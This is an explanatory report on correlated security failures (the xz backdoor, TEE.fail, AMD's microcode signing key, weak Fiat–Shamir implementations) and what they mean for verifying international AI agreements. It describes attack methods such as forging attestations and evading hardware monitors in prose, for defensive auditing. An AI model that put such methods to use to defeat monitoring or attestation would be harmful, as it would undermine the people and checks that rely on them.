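Competing companies have already sold ordinary processors with the same vulnerable core. In January 2018 Arm published a list of its cores that were vulnerable to Spectre, a weakness in how processors guess which instructions to run next. Wrong guesses can leave traces that reveal secret data. The list included the Cortex-A72, which Qualcomm of the United States, MediaTek of Taiwan and Huawei of China had all built into phone chips.

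Many of those chips also contained the Cortex-A53, a simpler Arm core that was not vulnerable. A buyer would have needed to know which cores a chip contained and which of them handled secret data, but could not learn either from the chip's brand name.

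## The xz backdoor, 2024, and checks on how software is built

The flaws described so far were mistakes. In 2024 the public learned that someone had put one into a shared library on purpose.

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and it includes liblzma, a library that other programs call. Linux package installers and the Linux kernel use it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. The two newest releases contained a backdoor that would have let its maker run commands on other people's servers.

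### How a newcomer became a maintainer

One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after XZ Utils since 2009. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending in small improvements. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed what followed from the project's records:

- **Early 2022:** The project accepted Jia Tan's first changes.
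- **May and June 2022:** Other accounts pressed Collin to bring in more maintainers. He replied that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would have a bigger role.
- **December 2022:** Jia Tan set up the project's new home on GitHub, which gave him control of it, and made his first release.
- **June 2023:** An account with little other activity contributed a feature that the backdoor later relied on. It is still unclear whether this was part of the plan.
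- **January to March 2024:** Jia Tan added the malicious code and published it in versions 5.6.0 (24 February) and 5.6.1 (9 March).

The attacker was making releases within 14 months of his first message, and the operation lasted about two years and five months. Only eight of his contributions were malicious. Most of his work went into documentation and translations, which were useful and attracted little scrutiny.

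His position also gave him influence outside the project. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs strange input to find bugs. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan asked Google to stop testing the new feature. Because he was a listed contact for XZ Utils, an automatic check labelled his request "ready to merge", and Google's team quickly approved it.

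*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) scores open-source projects on how attractive they are to such an attacker. XZ Utils got the maximum of 1.0 on two measures of how much important Debian software depends on it, but only 0.21 for popularity among developers, so a great deal of software relied on a project that few people were watching. But the scores came after the attack, so they don't show that the method would identify the next target.

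Lins and colleagues speculate that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was responsible for the xz backdoor. A Prover with similar resources could start work on a library years before anyone signed an AI agreement.

### A link that distributors added

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH did not use liblzma. The connection came from Linux distributions, the projects and companies that assemble thousands of separate programs into a complete operating system. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH:

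1. They wanted the SSH server to tell systemd, the program that starts and stops services, when it was ready.
2. They patched OpenSSH to send this message through systemd's own library, libsystemd.
3. Because libsystemd depended on liblzma, starting the SSH server also loaded liblzma.

Code in a compression library could then interfere with the program that decided who could log in. Neither OpenSSH's developers nor Collin had chosen this transitive dependency, and it did not appear in OpenSSH's original source code.

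A product's name and version are therefore not enough to identify its dependencies, because distributors can add their own. Debian and Fedora are separate projects with different package formats, but both had added the link. A buyer who ran one server on each would still have had two SSH servers that depended on the same library.

Debian had the affected versions in its testing and development branches. Fedora had them in Rawhide, its development branch, and in the beta of Fedora 40. Linux Compatible also lists advisories from Arch, Gentoo and the Debian-based Kali. Malka (2025), a NixOS developer, writes in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that NixOS shipped a malicious version too.

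Arch and Gentoo had not added the systemd patch to their SSH servers, so the chain was missing there. The malicious build script also acted only during a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is Fedora's format). The copies on Arch, Gentoo and NixOS should therefore have been inactive.

Most stable systems never received the malicious releases, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. But in August 2025, the security firm Binarly reported that at least 35 images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor, including old Debian images.

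Since the attack, systemd's developers have been reducing its dependencies, and OpenSSH's have looked for ways to make the distributors' patch unnecessary.

### How Andres Freund noticed it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian development systems were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that normally took about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen odd errors from a memory-checking tool. He traced both to liblzma and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the same code in the official xz release.

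Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. He wrote that he was not a security researcher. No audit or scanner had reported the backdoor, and it might have reached stable systems if it had run half a second faster.

Debian went back to an older version of xz and halted its package builds. Collin had to review nearly three years of contributions for other malicious changes.

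### Why a component list would have looked normal

If the power meter in an AI data centre had run Debian's testing branch in March 2024, a good SBOM would have listed XZ Utils 5.6.1, and every field could have been correct. The component's digital fingerprint would have matched the official release, which had a valid signature because Jia Tan, a real maintainer, signed it.

INDaaS, the cloud auditing system, could have shown that the SSH server on every Debian machine depended on liblzma, but it could not have detected anything wrong with the library, just as it could not have detected the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL.

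The backdoor depended on a difference between two versions of the source code. Developers keep source code in a public repository, which records every change. For each release, many projects also upload a source archive, which distributions download and build. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in repository files that looked like test data. Unreadable files seemed normal there because a compression library needs damaged files for its tests. Only the archive contained the altered build file that unpacked the hidden code and put it into liblzma.

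Anyone who reviewed the repository therefore read slightly different code from what the distributions built. Several kinds of check are meant to detect mismatches between the code people read and the program they run, but most would not have stopped this attack.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same program, down to the last bit. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, describes how Debian checks this:

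1. When Debian builds a package, it records the exact tools and versions in a small file.
2. An independent machine uses the record to recreate the same environment.
3. It builds the package again from the same source.
4. It compares the result with the package that Debian distributes.

Most mismatches have innocent causes. For instance, a program may contain the time it was built or the name of the folder it was built in. Developers have to remove such differences before a mismatch can serve as a warning.

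This check can catch an attacker who breaks into a distributor's build machine and alters the finished package. In AI verification, a Prover and a Verifier could each build a network tap's software from source code that both had inspected, so neither would need to trust the other's copy.

Comparing builds from different machines would not have caught the xz backdoor, because every uncompromised machine that started with the malicious archive would have produced the same malicious library. Lins and colleagues make this point about compromised archives in general.

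They also suggest a public log that ties each release to a particular version of the source. If a thief published software with a stolen signing key, the real maintainer could spot the unexpected entry. The log might not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the maintainer checking it might have been Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor.

Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes these checks, reports on a newer approach by Ron and Monperrus. In their approach, the compiler, which turns source code into a program a processor can run, also produces a cryptographic proof that it used the claimed source. The buyer can check the proof without recreating the build environment. For xz, the proof could have been valid even though the source archive was malicious.

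### Comparing the archive with the public source

Comparing the archive with the repository is the check that best fits the attack, because even a simple file comparison would have shown the altered build file. However, archives often differ from the repository for a good reason: maintainers add finished manuals and ready-made build scripts so that users need fewer tools. A reviewer would therefore have had to notice a few malicious lines among a lot of harmless generated text.

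PostgreSQL avoids this problem by making its archive reproducible, so anyone can regenerate it from the repository and check that the two match exactly. A distribution that required this would have caught the altered xz archive. But each project's maintainers have to set it up, and Jia Tan, as an xz maintainer, had a strong motive not to.

Malka proposes a check that distributions can run without the maintainers' help. A distribution builds the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then compares the results. If the extra files are harmless, the two programs should be identical.

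This test might have missed the xz backdoor on NixOS. The malicious script did nothing outside a Debian or RPM build, so both libraries might have been clean and identical, leading NixOS to conclude that the archive was safe. The same test in a Debian build environment should have exposed the backdoor. A Verifier would need to test software under the same conditions as on the real device, because an attacker can make the code harmless elsewhere.

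Distributions can also ignore the maintainer's archive and build from the repository, or from the plain copy that GitHub generates automatically. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the automatic copy, and for 9 more the researchers could not tell where the code came from.

An auditor who has only the archive may also struggle to find the matching version in the repository. Developers usually label the version they release, but the labels can be missing or wrong. Reproducible Builds describes a test of 2,984 popular Python packages by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Labels worked for 85%. For the rest, an auditor would have had to search over 10.3 million changes. The researchers' tool, VCAligner, cut this to under 65,000 by matching files by content.

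All of these methods assume that the repository has not been compromised. If Jia Tan had also put the altered build file there, the archive would have matched the repository. The whole attack would then have been in public view, making discovery more likely but far from certain. The malicious test files were in the repository for weeks, and nobody reported them before Freund.

### Building a compiler from a tiny seed

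Developers normally build a new compiler with an older one. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how an attacker could exploit this. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor to the programs it builds and copy its own malicious code into any new compiler it builds. Developers could then inspect the new compiler's source code and find nothing wrong.

A bootstrapped build removes the need to trust an old compiler. Malka describes the approach, which the Guix distribution has taken furthest:

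1. Start with a program small enough for a person to check completely. Guix uses one of 357 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of text.
2. Use it to build a very simple assembler, a tool that turns basic instructions into machine code.
3. Use that to build a more capable assembler, and continue in small steps, each from readable source code.
4. Eventually build a modern compiler, then use it to build everything else.

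A master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau presents his compiler, pnut, which can be built with any standard Unix command shell (the program that runs typed commands). An auditor could repeat the build with several shells and compare the results.

A bootstrapped build would not have caught the xz backdoor, because the compilers had not been tampered with and the malicious code came with the source. Bootstrapping was also why NixOS used the compromised archive. Building xz from the repository requires the tool Autoconf, and in NixOS building Autoconf requires xz. The maintainer's archive avoided this circular dependency by including a ready-made build script.

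The method also requires trusting the processor that runs the seed and, usually, an operating system that somebody else built, since either could interfere.

### Diverse double-compiling

The American computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a way to test an existing compiler without building everything from a seed. To check compiler A, an auditor needs A's source code and an unrelated compiler, T.

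1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, B1, will differ from A bit for bit, because T writes machine code in its own way. But it should behave like A.
2. Use B1 to compile A's source code again. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A.

If A has not been tampered with and originally compiled itself, B2 should be identical to it, because both came from the same source code and the compilers that produced them should behave the same way. If A contains a backdoor that is not in its source, B2 will normally lack it and the two will differ. The builds must be reproducible, or harmless differences would also cause a mismatch.

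T can contain backdoors, as long as none of them would put the same malicious code into B2. This is an unusually clear case of diversity providing security, but it depends on T being independent of A. If T were a fork of A, both could have inherited the same backdoor, and the test would still pass. An auditor should first check whether the two compilers share an origin, especially for AI chips, since several chip makers base their compilers on the same open-source project.

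Diverse double-compiling and a bootstrapped build would both have missed the xz backdoor. They test whether the compiler adds something that is not in the source, and the backdoor was already in the source archive.

### How much software builds reproducibly in 2026

Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced in May that Debian would keep new packages out of its testing branch, which becomes the next stable release, if nobody could reproduce them. Debian also blocks packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

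The shares vary a great deal between kinds of software. The Debian figures here are for the common amd64 type of processor:

| Software | Identical when rebuilt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, forky | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's current release, trixie | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Nix packages | Over 90% | Reproducible Builds |
| F-Droid's Android apps | About 78% | Reproducible Builds |
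| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool | Reproducible Builds |
| Docker images from GitHub projects | 2.7% | Reproducible Builds |

The Debian figures come from rebuilding the packages that users receive. Debian also runs a harder test that varies the build conditions, and Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages as reproducible in that test. Gevers considers the first test more relevant to users, and it is also closer to what a Verifier would need.

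The F-Droid figure shows how reproducibility can decline over time. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed the reproducibility test when F-Droid published them. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the published versions, which is about 78% of the total. The usual obstacle was a missing dependency. A Verifier that may need to check a device's software years later should keep copies of every tool and library used to build it.

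For Docker images, the share covers only projects that could be built, and it rose to about 21% after researchers adjusted the build settings. The low Python figures are also less alarming than they look. The tool daleq4py, which ignores differences it treats as harmless, accepted 60.2% or 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. An auditor who relies on the tool must trust its rules about what is harmless.

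Rebuilding gives more assurance when several unconnected people do it. Levsen, who helps run Debian's rebuilding service, asks his audience whether they want to put all their trust in him. He counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian and about five for Arch. They all run the same program, rebuilderd, so a flaw in it could make all of them falsely report a match.

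## Shared standards and design choices without shared code, 2022 to 2026

Products can share a flaw without sharing a component, as the early Wi-Fi routers did with WEP. Their makers may have accepted the same engineering compromise, used a standard method for the wrong purpose, or misread the same paper. Since 2022, researchers have found examples in server processors and cryptographic proofs. Comparing component lists would not have revealed these flaws, because a software bill of materials (SBOM) has no field for a compromise or a misreading.

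### TEE.fail: the same memory encryption at Intel and AMD

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Enclaves encrypt their data in memory and can sign attestations of the software inside them.

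Intel and AMD are competitors that design their own processors, but The Hacker News reports that both chose the same deterministic encryption mode, AES-XTS. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) describes extracting secret keys from both companies' enclaves with the same equipment, which recorded the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. A Verifier that didn't know about the shared design choice might treat the two companies' enclaves as independent checks.

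Deterministic encryption always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same ciphertext. Suppose one place holds either "yes" or "no", and "yes" always appears there as 8F2C. An observer without the key can still see when 8F2C comes back, and if they work out once that it means "yes", they can recognise it every time.

Probabilistic encryption avoids this by mixing in a value that changes with each write, so "yes" might appear as 8F2C after one write and 51D0 after the next. But the processor has to keep track of those values to decrypt the data, which takes memory and time. This was practical for Intel's earlier PC enclaves because they protected little memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed the encryption to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. AMD also had to protect very large server memories and made the same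 compromise.

Software can add the changing values, but with high overhead. A reader commenting on *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a method that puts a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory that protected data takes up.

### What the attack achieved

The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

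The results differed between the two companies:

- **Intel:** Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false SGX and TDX attestations for software running with no protection at all.
- **AMD:** They extracted signing keys that OpenSSL was using inside a protected virtual machine. The machine had AMD's newest defence, Ciphertext Hiding, which stops other software from seeing the encrypted memory but does nothing about someone recording the traffic on the wires.

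The evidence of forged attestation is therefore stronger for Intel. The AMD result is still serious, because a device that signs power readings inside such a virtual machine could lose its signing key in the same way. The attack worked even though the OpenSSL code took the same time whatever the key was, a precaution that would have prevented a timing leak like the one in Infineon's security chips.

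A single compromised Intel machine can produce false attestations for many others. A Prover with 10,000 servers could spend as long as it needed compromising one, then use that server's key to sign for the rest. A Verifier could make this harder by recording which processor belongs in which server and watching for any processor that signs too often.

Two similar attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail, but they worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail works on servers with the newer DDR5, and Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of server processor that the attack affects. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) traces all three attacks to deterministic encryption. Buying newer servers did not remove this shared weakness, and neither did buying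 from a second company.

### Why NVIDIA's attestation failed too

NVIDIA puts a unique private signing key into each of its recent data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) during manufacture. Intel describes the enclaves on the CPU and the GPU as "independent TEEs".

A program on the main processor sends work to the GPU and collects the results, so the customer needs to trust both chips. NVIDIA explains that its attestation service checks the GPU's signed report together with one from an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP enclave on the main processor. The enclave is thus a trust anchor, meaning that the rest of the attestation depends on it being trustworthy. If the enclave's report is false, a genuine GPU report no longer shows where the customer's work is running.

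With a false Intel attestation, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to break the GPU's key. They then ran AI programs with no enclave protection and still passed NVIDIA's check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes their explanation that NVIDIA's system relies on these protected virtual machines as its trust anchor.

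An auditor who compared only the chips would have counted two signing keys from two companies. But an attestation is reliable only if both keys are safe, so they would be under an OR gate in a fault graph.

### An exclusion that covers the Prover

AMD does not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and cites an earlier technical paper that said the same. Intel also kept its earlier exclusion of such attacks.

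Both companies had said before the attack that their enclaves were not designed to stop physical attacks, which is a reasonable limit for an ordinary cloud service. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the servers, so the enclave mainly has to stop malicious software. Schneier disagrees, and argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

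Schneier's view is more relevant to AI verification, because the Prover owns the building, employs the guards and controls the operating system. Intel's and AMD's designs both assume that the data centre operator will keep attackers away from the hardware, but under an AI agreement the operator may be the attacker.

Intel's first enclaves were closer to what a Verifier needs. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX for desktop PCs and expected the attacker to be the computer's owner, whom film companies wanted to stop from copying their films. When Intel moved enclaves to servers, it gave up some of the memory protections, including the one against replacing current data with an older copy. Intel kept the name SGX, so a component list that gave only the name would not show this change.

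### Changes since October 2025

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. A data centre that already has them would need new hardware.

Some companies that rely on enclaves have started checking where the servers are. Secret Labs, which works on a privacy-focused blockchain, set up the Proof of Cloud group with several similar companies. Its members confirm that one another's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. Other operators are listing individual processors they trust.

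Checking the location makes sense when the danger is an unknown person with a server at home, but it would achieve little against a Prover whose own data centre is the approved location. A list of trusted processors could be more useful if inspectors had sealed the servers and could tell whether anyone had opened them.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, extends encryption to every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says customers can check the system through attestation. Because NVIDIA also makes the main processors, the GPUs no longer need an Intel or AMD enclave as their trust anchor, but the check now relies on one company for both the GPUs and the main processors.

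Memory encryption alone does not rule out another attack like TEE.fail, since the Intel and AMD servers it attacked also encrypted their memory. A Verifier should ask NVIDIA whether the same data at the same memory address still produces the same ciphertext, and whether it considers physical attacks in scope.

### AMD's microcode and the example key

Microcode is the instructions inside a processor that control how it runs ordinary programs. AMD can fix processor bugs by releasing new microcode, and each processor checks AMD's signature before accepting it. In February 2025, Google disclosed that its researchers had bypassed this check on four generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4.

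To check a signature, the processor calculates short fingerprints of AMD's public key and of the update. This is usually done with a secure hash function, which makes it practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. AMD instead used CMAC, a standard method designed to let two parties who share a secret key detect changes to a message. Anyone who knows the key can create a different message with the same fingerprint.

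Every processor therefore had to contain the key, and learning it from one was enough to attack all the others that used it. Google's researchers obtained the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their write-up, which confirms that it was an example key from an appendix to a NIST publication on CMAC. Unlike the TPM makers, who had copied reference code, AMD had copied only this 16-byte number, which it kept using until at least Zen 4.

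Changing the example key would not have fixed AMD's design, although using it looks careless. Solar Designer argued that any other fixed key would have led to the same outcome. Google's researchers had the key before they knew where it came from, and they thought it safe to assume that no such key would stay secret forever.

The flaw let someone with full control of a server's operating system load malicious microcode. Openwall (2025) reproduces Google's warning that this could compromise the virtual machines that AMD's enclaves protect. A Prover would normally have that level of control, and for this attack would not need to attach anything to the memory.

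AMD fixed the flaw with a proper hash function and an update that installs the new check before anyone can load false microcode. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers the fix on 17 December. In January 2025, about two weeks before the planned announcement, the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public support page. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk from late 2025, Kollenda extends the list of affected processors to Zen 5 and notes that AMD has released patches for only some of them.

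All of these processors came from one company, so the case is weaker evidence than TEE.fail of rivals failing together. But NIST's examples are public, so two companies that shared no code could both have copied the same key.

### The Fiat–Shamir step in cryptographic proofs

Some of the systems for sharing SBOMs privately use zero-knowledge proofs. Many such proofs began as a conversation in which a checker asks random questions. Schnorr's proof is one of the simplest. Suppose Ana has a secret number, 7, and has published the remainder of 2⁷ after division by 23, which is 13. She wants to prove that she knows the secret:

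1. Ana picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. This is her commitment.
2. The checker sends a random challenge, 4.
3. Ana sends the answer 3 + (4 × 7) = 31.
4. The checker calculates 2³¹ and 8 × 13⁴. Both leave a remainder of 6 after division by 23, so the checker accepts.

Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work back from the published number to the secret. The random challenge prevents cheating because Ana has to commit before she knows what it will be.

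A conversation is inconvenient if thousands of people want to check the same proof. In the 1980s Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the checker's random challenge with a hash of the public information. Ana computes this hash herself, but she can't predict it without fixing the inputs first. Anyone can recalculate it later.

This works only if the hash covers everything public, including the claim and the commitment. If a program hashes the commitment but leaves out the claim (here, the published number 13), a cheat can choose the commitment and answer first, then calculate a claim that fits them. The proof will pass even though the cheat doesn't know a secret that matches the claim.

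In PlonK, a widely used proof system, a cheat could freely choose all but one of the public values and solve a simple equation for the last. Suppose a company had to prove three public values about an AI training run: its size, its date and a reference number. A dishonest company could lie about the size and date, then solve for the reference number that balances the equation. The lie would go unnoticed if nobody checked whether the reference number made sense.

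### How separate teams made the same mistake

The security company Trail of Bits found this kind of error in seven public software projects, including ones from the Dutch bank ING and the blockchain companies ConsenSys and Dusk Network. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) attributes the errors largely to the papers that developers had to work from:

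- The paper on Bulletproofs, another proof system, recommended an insecure way to calculate the hash. A team that followed it exactly would have copied the mistake. Its authors corrected the paper after Trail of Bits contacted them.
- The PlonK paper told developers to hash the "transcript" without stating explicitly what that included. Several teams left something out.
- Most other papers described only the conversation. They mentioned that the Fiat–Shamir step could replace the checker's questions, cited the original publication and gave no further instructions.

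These projects were not unusual. In a larger survey, Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) found a weak Fiat–Shamir step in 36 implementations across 12 proof systems. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) reported in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, slides from a talk on the same survey, that more than 75 implementations were examined, so at most just under half had the error. In two blockchain systems, the error could have let someone create unlimited money.

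Some of the 36 may have shared code, since Trail of Bits also had to notify teams maintaining forks of the projects it examined. Copied code is unlikely to explain all the errors, because they were in 12 different proof systems and Trail of Bits could trace some directly to the papers.

Many teams did get the step right. Trail of Bits notes that most of the correct implementations it saw came from teams that had reviewed their code internally and, typically, also hired outside auditors. Separate implementations were therefore still useful, but they protected less than they had against Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that the other TLS libraries did not have.

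ConsenSys fixed one omission in its proof software, gnark, in 2022, but in September 2023 auditors found another, in which gnark calculated one later challenge without including two parts of the proof. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, showed that a cheat could use this to prove false claims every time. They note that developers sometimes depart from the standard method to make their programs faster. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov describe several other mistakes with the Fiat–Shamir step, all of which allow forged proofs.

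The method itself may also be unsafe for some proof systems, in which case two correct implementations could accept the same false claim. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presented practical attacks on the method, and Ciobotaru and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that even the strong form may not be enough for the GKR family of proofs.

Trail of Bits suggested publishing test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. A program that left out part of the hash would produce a different output and fail the test. The samples would need to be correct, because an error would spread to every team that used them. They would also need a clear warning against use in real products, because AMD's microcode key came from a set of published examples.

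### Listing inherited design choices

An auditor can record design choices in the same way as components. Suppose a Verifier's network tap sends its data to an Intel server and its power meter sends readings to an AMD server. The two servers run different software and have no chips in common, but a list of design choices might look like this:

| Design choice | Network tap's server | Power meter's server |
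|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory encryption | AES-XTS | AES-XTS |
| Same data gives same ciphertext | Yes | Yes |
| Company behind the attestation key | Intel | AMD |
| Attacks the maker excludes | Physical | Physical |
| Who controls the building | The Prover | The Prover |

The first and fourth rows differ, which is as far as a comparison of brands would go. The other four are the same, and together they describe the conditions for TEE.fail. To fill in such a list, an auditor would need four kinds of information:

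- **Specification versions:** The list should give the exact version and date of every standard or paper that the developers followed. "Uses Bulletproofs" could refer to the paper before or after its correction. Where a text is ambiguous, the auditor should ask each team how it understood the passage. They can also change the public claim in a valid proof and check that every implementation rejects it.
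- **Cipher modes:** "AES" is too vague, because it can be part of both deterministic and probabilistic encryption. The list needs the mode and its purpose. A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) for an AMD processor could have listed CMAC, a respectable standard, without showing that AMD used it as a hash function.
- **Sample constants:** An auditor can collect the keys and other numbers printed in standards and search each product's firmware for them. A match needs a closer look, since many cryptographic libraries contain these numbers for harmless self-tests. The search can also miss a key built into the chip itself, so the maker should have to declare where each fixed key came from.
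- **Trust anchors:** For each signature, the auditor should ask what has to be true for it to mean anything, and then ask the same about the answer. NVIDIA's GPU attestation leads to an enclave on the main processor, then to a key that Intel certifies, and finally to whoever can open the server.

Most of the matches will be harmless. Nearly every product uses AES, and two products that use it correctly are probably safer than one with a cipher its maker invented. The auditor should start with choices that every device relies on and nobody can change after manufacture, such as the memory encryption in a processor.

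## What the proposed AI verification systems would have in common, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built most of the proposed AI verification systems yet, so an auditor can't inspect them. But researchers have described what the devices would do and named some of the parts they would need. Other parts are easy to infer. For example, a device that signs its readings needs signing code, even if the paper about it doesn't name a library.

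Drawing on several proposals may add less variety than it appears to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found "substantial overlap", with most policies being slight variants of the same approaches. Seven of the eight included on-site inspectors. Four included on-chip checks, and the same four included off-chip checks. The paper compared policies, so it can't show whether the devices would contain the same parts.

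### On-chip attestation

On-chip attestation records which models, data and code a chip has used. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, it works like this:

1. The Prover loads a job and declares whether it will train a model or run one. It also declares where in memory the data and the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) will be.
2. The chip's system software checks whether the code and data match the declaration.
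3. The software tests the model against the rules, or signs a record so that the Verifier can test it later.
4. The chip keeps a count of its signed records, so the Prover can't quietly delete one.

Baker and colleagues say this needs secure boot on the AI chips and on the main processors beside them, as well as a signing key that the Prover can't read. The system software would probably also need a cryptographic library, and code that recognises how common AI frameworks arrange a model in memory. An AI framework is ready-made code for building, training or running models.

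Current chips are a weak foundation for AI verification. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's secure enclaves and roots of trust.

A simpler on-chip design would only count the calculations a chip performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to build such a meter:

- **Many small security blocks:** Each block checks a licence before letting part of the chip work. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100 chip. Ansari considers this redundancy a strength, but if the blocks were copies of one circuit, anyone who learned to fool one could probably fool them all.
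- **A guarantee processor:** One extra processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Its designers recommend basing it on an open root of trust, either OpenTitan or Caliptra. Ansari warns that it would be a single point of failure.
- **Existing counters:** NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find problems. Using these counters would be cheapest, but Ansari rates them weakest against an adversary because firmware can access them.

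Ansari classifies the guarantee processor as on-chip metering, while Baker and colleagues include the same proposal, known as FlexHEG, among network taps. A Verifier could therefore count it as part of a separate layer from the AI chip's own security features. If the processor and the chip both used Caliptra, a flaw in Caliptra could defeat both layers.

### Network taps

A network tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to process the traffic immediately or keep only a random sample of it.

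The Verifier would then re-run some of the recorded kernels, the small programs that AI chips execute, on computers that both sides have secured. It would also check that the sampled traffic fits the declared job and leaves no room for another. Baker and colleagues describe this check as an unsolved problem. One possible approach is to work out which kernels the declared code should produce, but this may require a compiler that both sides trust.

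A tap can't interpret encrypted traffic without the key. If the AI chips' secure enclaves encrypt their traffic, the Prover would have to disclose keys to computers it oversees or turn that encryption off. If it disclosed the keys, the tap layer would depend on key-handling code in the chips it is supposed to check.

The papers don't specify the operating system or cryptographic library inside a tap. A tap that stored data and signed its records would probably need both, although a very simple one might not need a full operating system.

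Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same open-source designs for taps and sensors. Each state might then accept a rival's device more readily, because it could inspect the design and would be using the same one itself. However, a state that found a flaw in its own copy could exploit the taps in its data centres, and its rival could do the same. The two countries' verification systems would therefore share a dependency, even if the taps had nothing in common with the power meters.

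### Analog sensors and re-execution

Analog sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They can't identify the model a chip is running, but they can show that the chip did more work than the Prover declared. For example, if the declared jobs should have used 8 megawatt-hours and the meters recorded 12, the Prover would have to explain the difference.

The Verifier would re-run parts of the declared jobs on a small group of computers called a trusted cluster. The Verifier would supply and operate the cluster, and the Prover would control what information leaves it.

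The sensors may be simple, but the cluster would need processors, an operating system, a compiler and an AI framework. The Verifier might also want the same type of AI chip as the Prover, so it could run the Prover's code directly. Off-chip checks were meant to avoid trusting the Prover's chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that a backdoor in chips of that type could ruin the test.

One proposal is for the Prover to convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware. The Verifier could also simulate the Prover's chips in software, but one expert interviewed put the overhead at around 10,000 times.

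Taps and sensors would both send data to trusted computers for analysis, and on-chip attestation could send its records there too. Baker and colleagues note that states might concentrate this analysis in a small number of clusters. If all three layers used one cluster, a Prover that compromised it could make them all report that nothing was wrong.

### The gateway device of June 2026

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre. Its main purpose is to stop the Prover from secretly extracting the results of undeclared work:

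1. All traffic between the AI computers and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet's header where the Prover could hide a message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't easily carry one.
3. It calculates hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the traffic's contents and sends only those to the Verifier.
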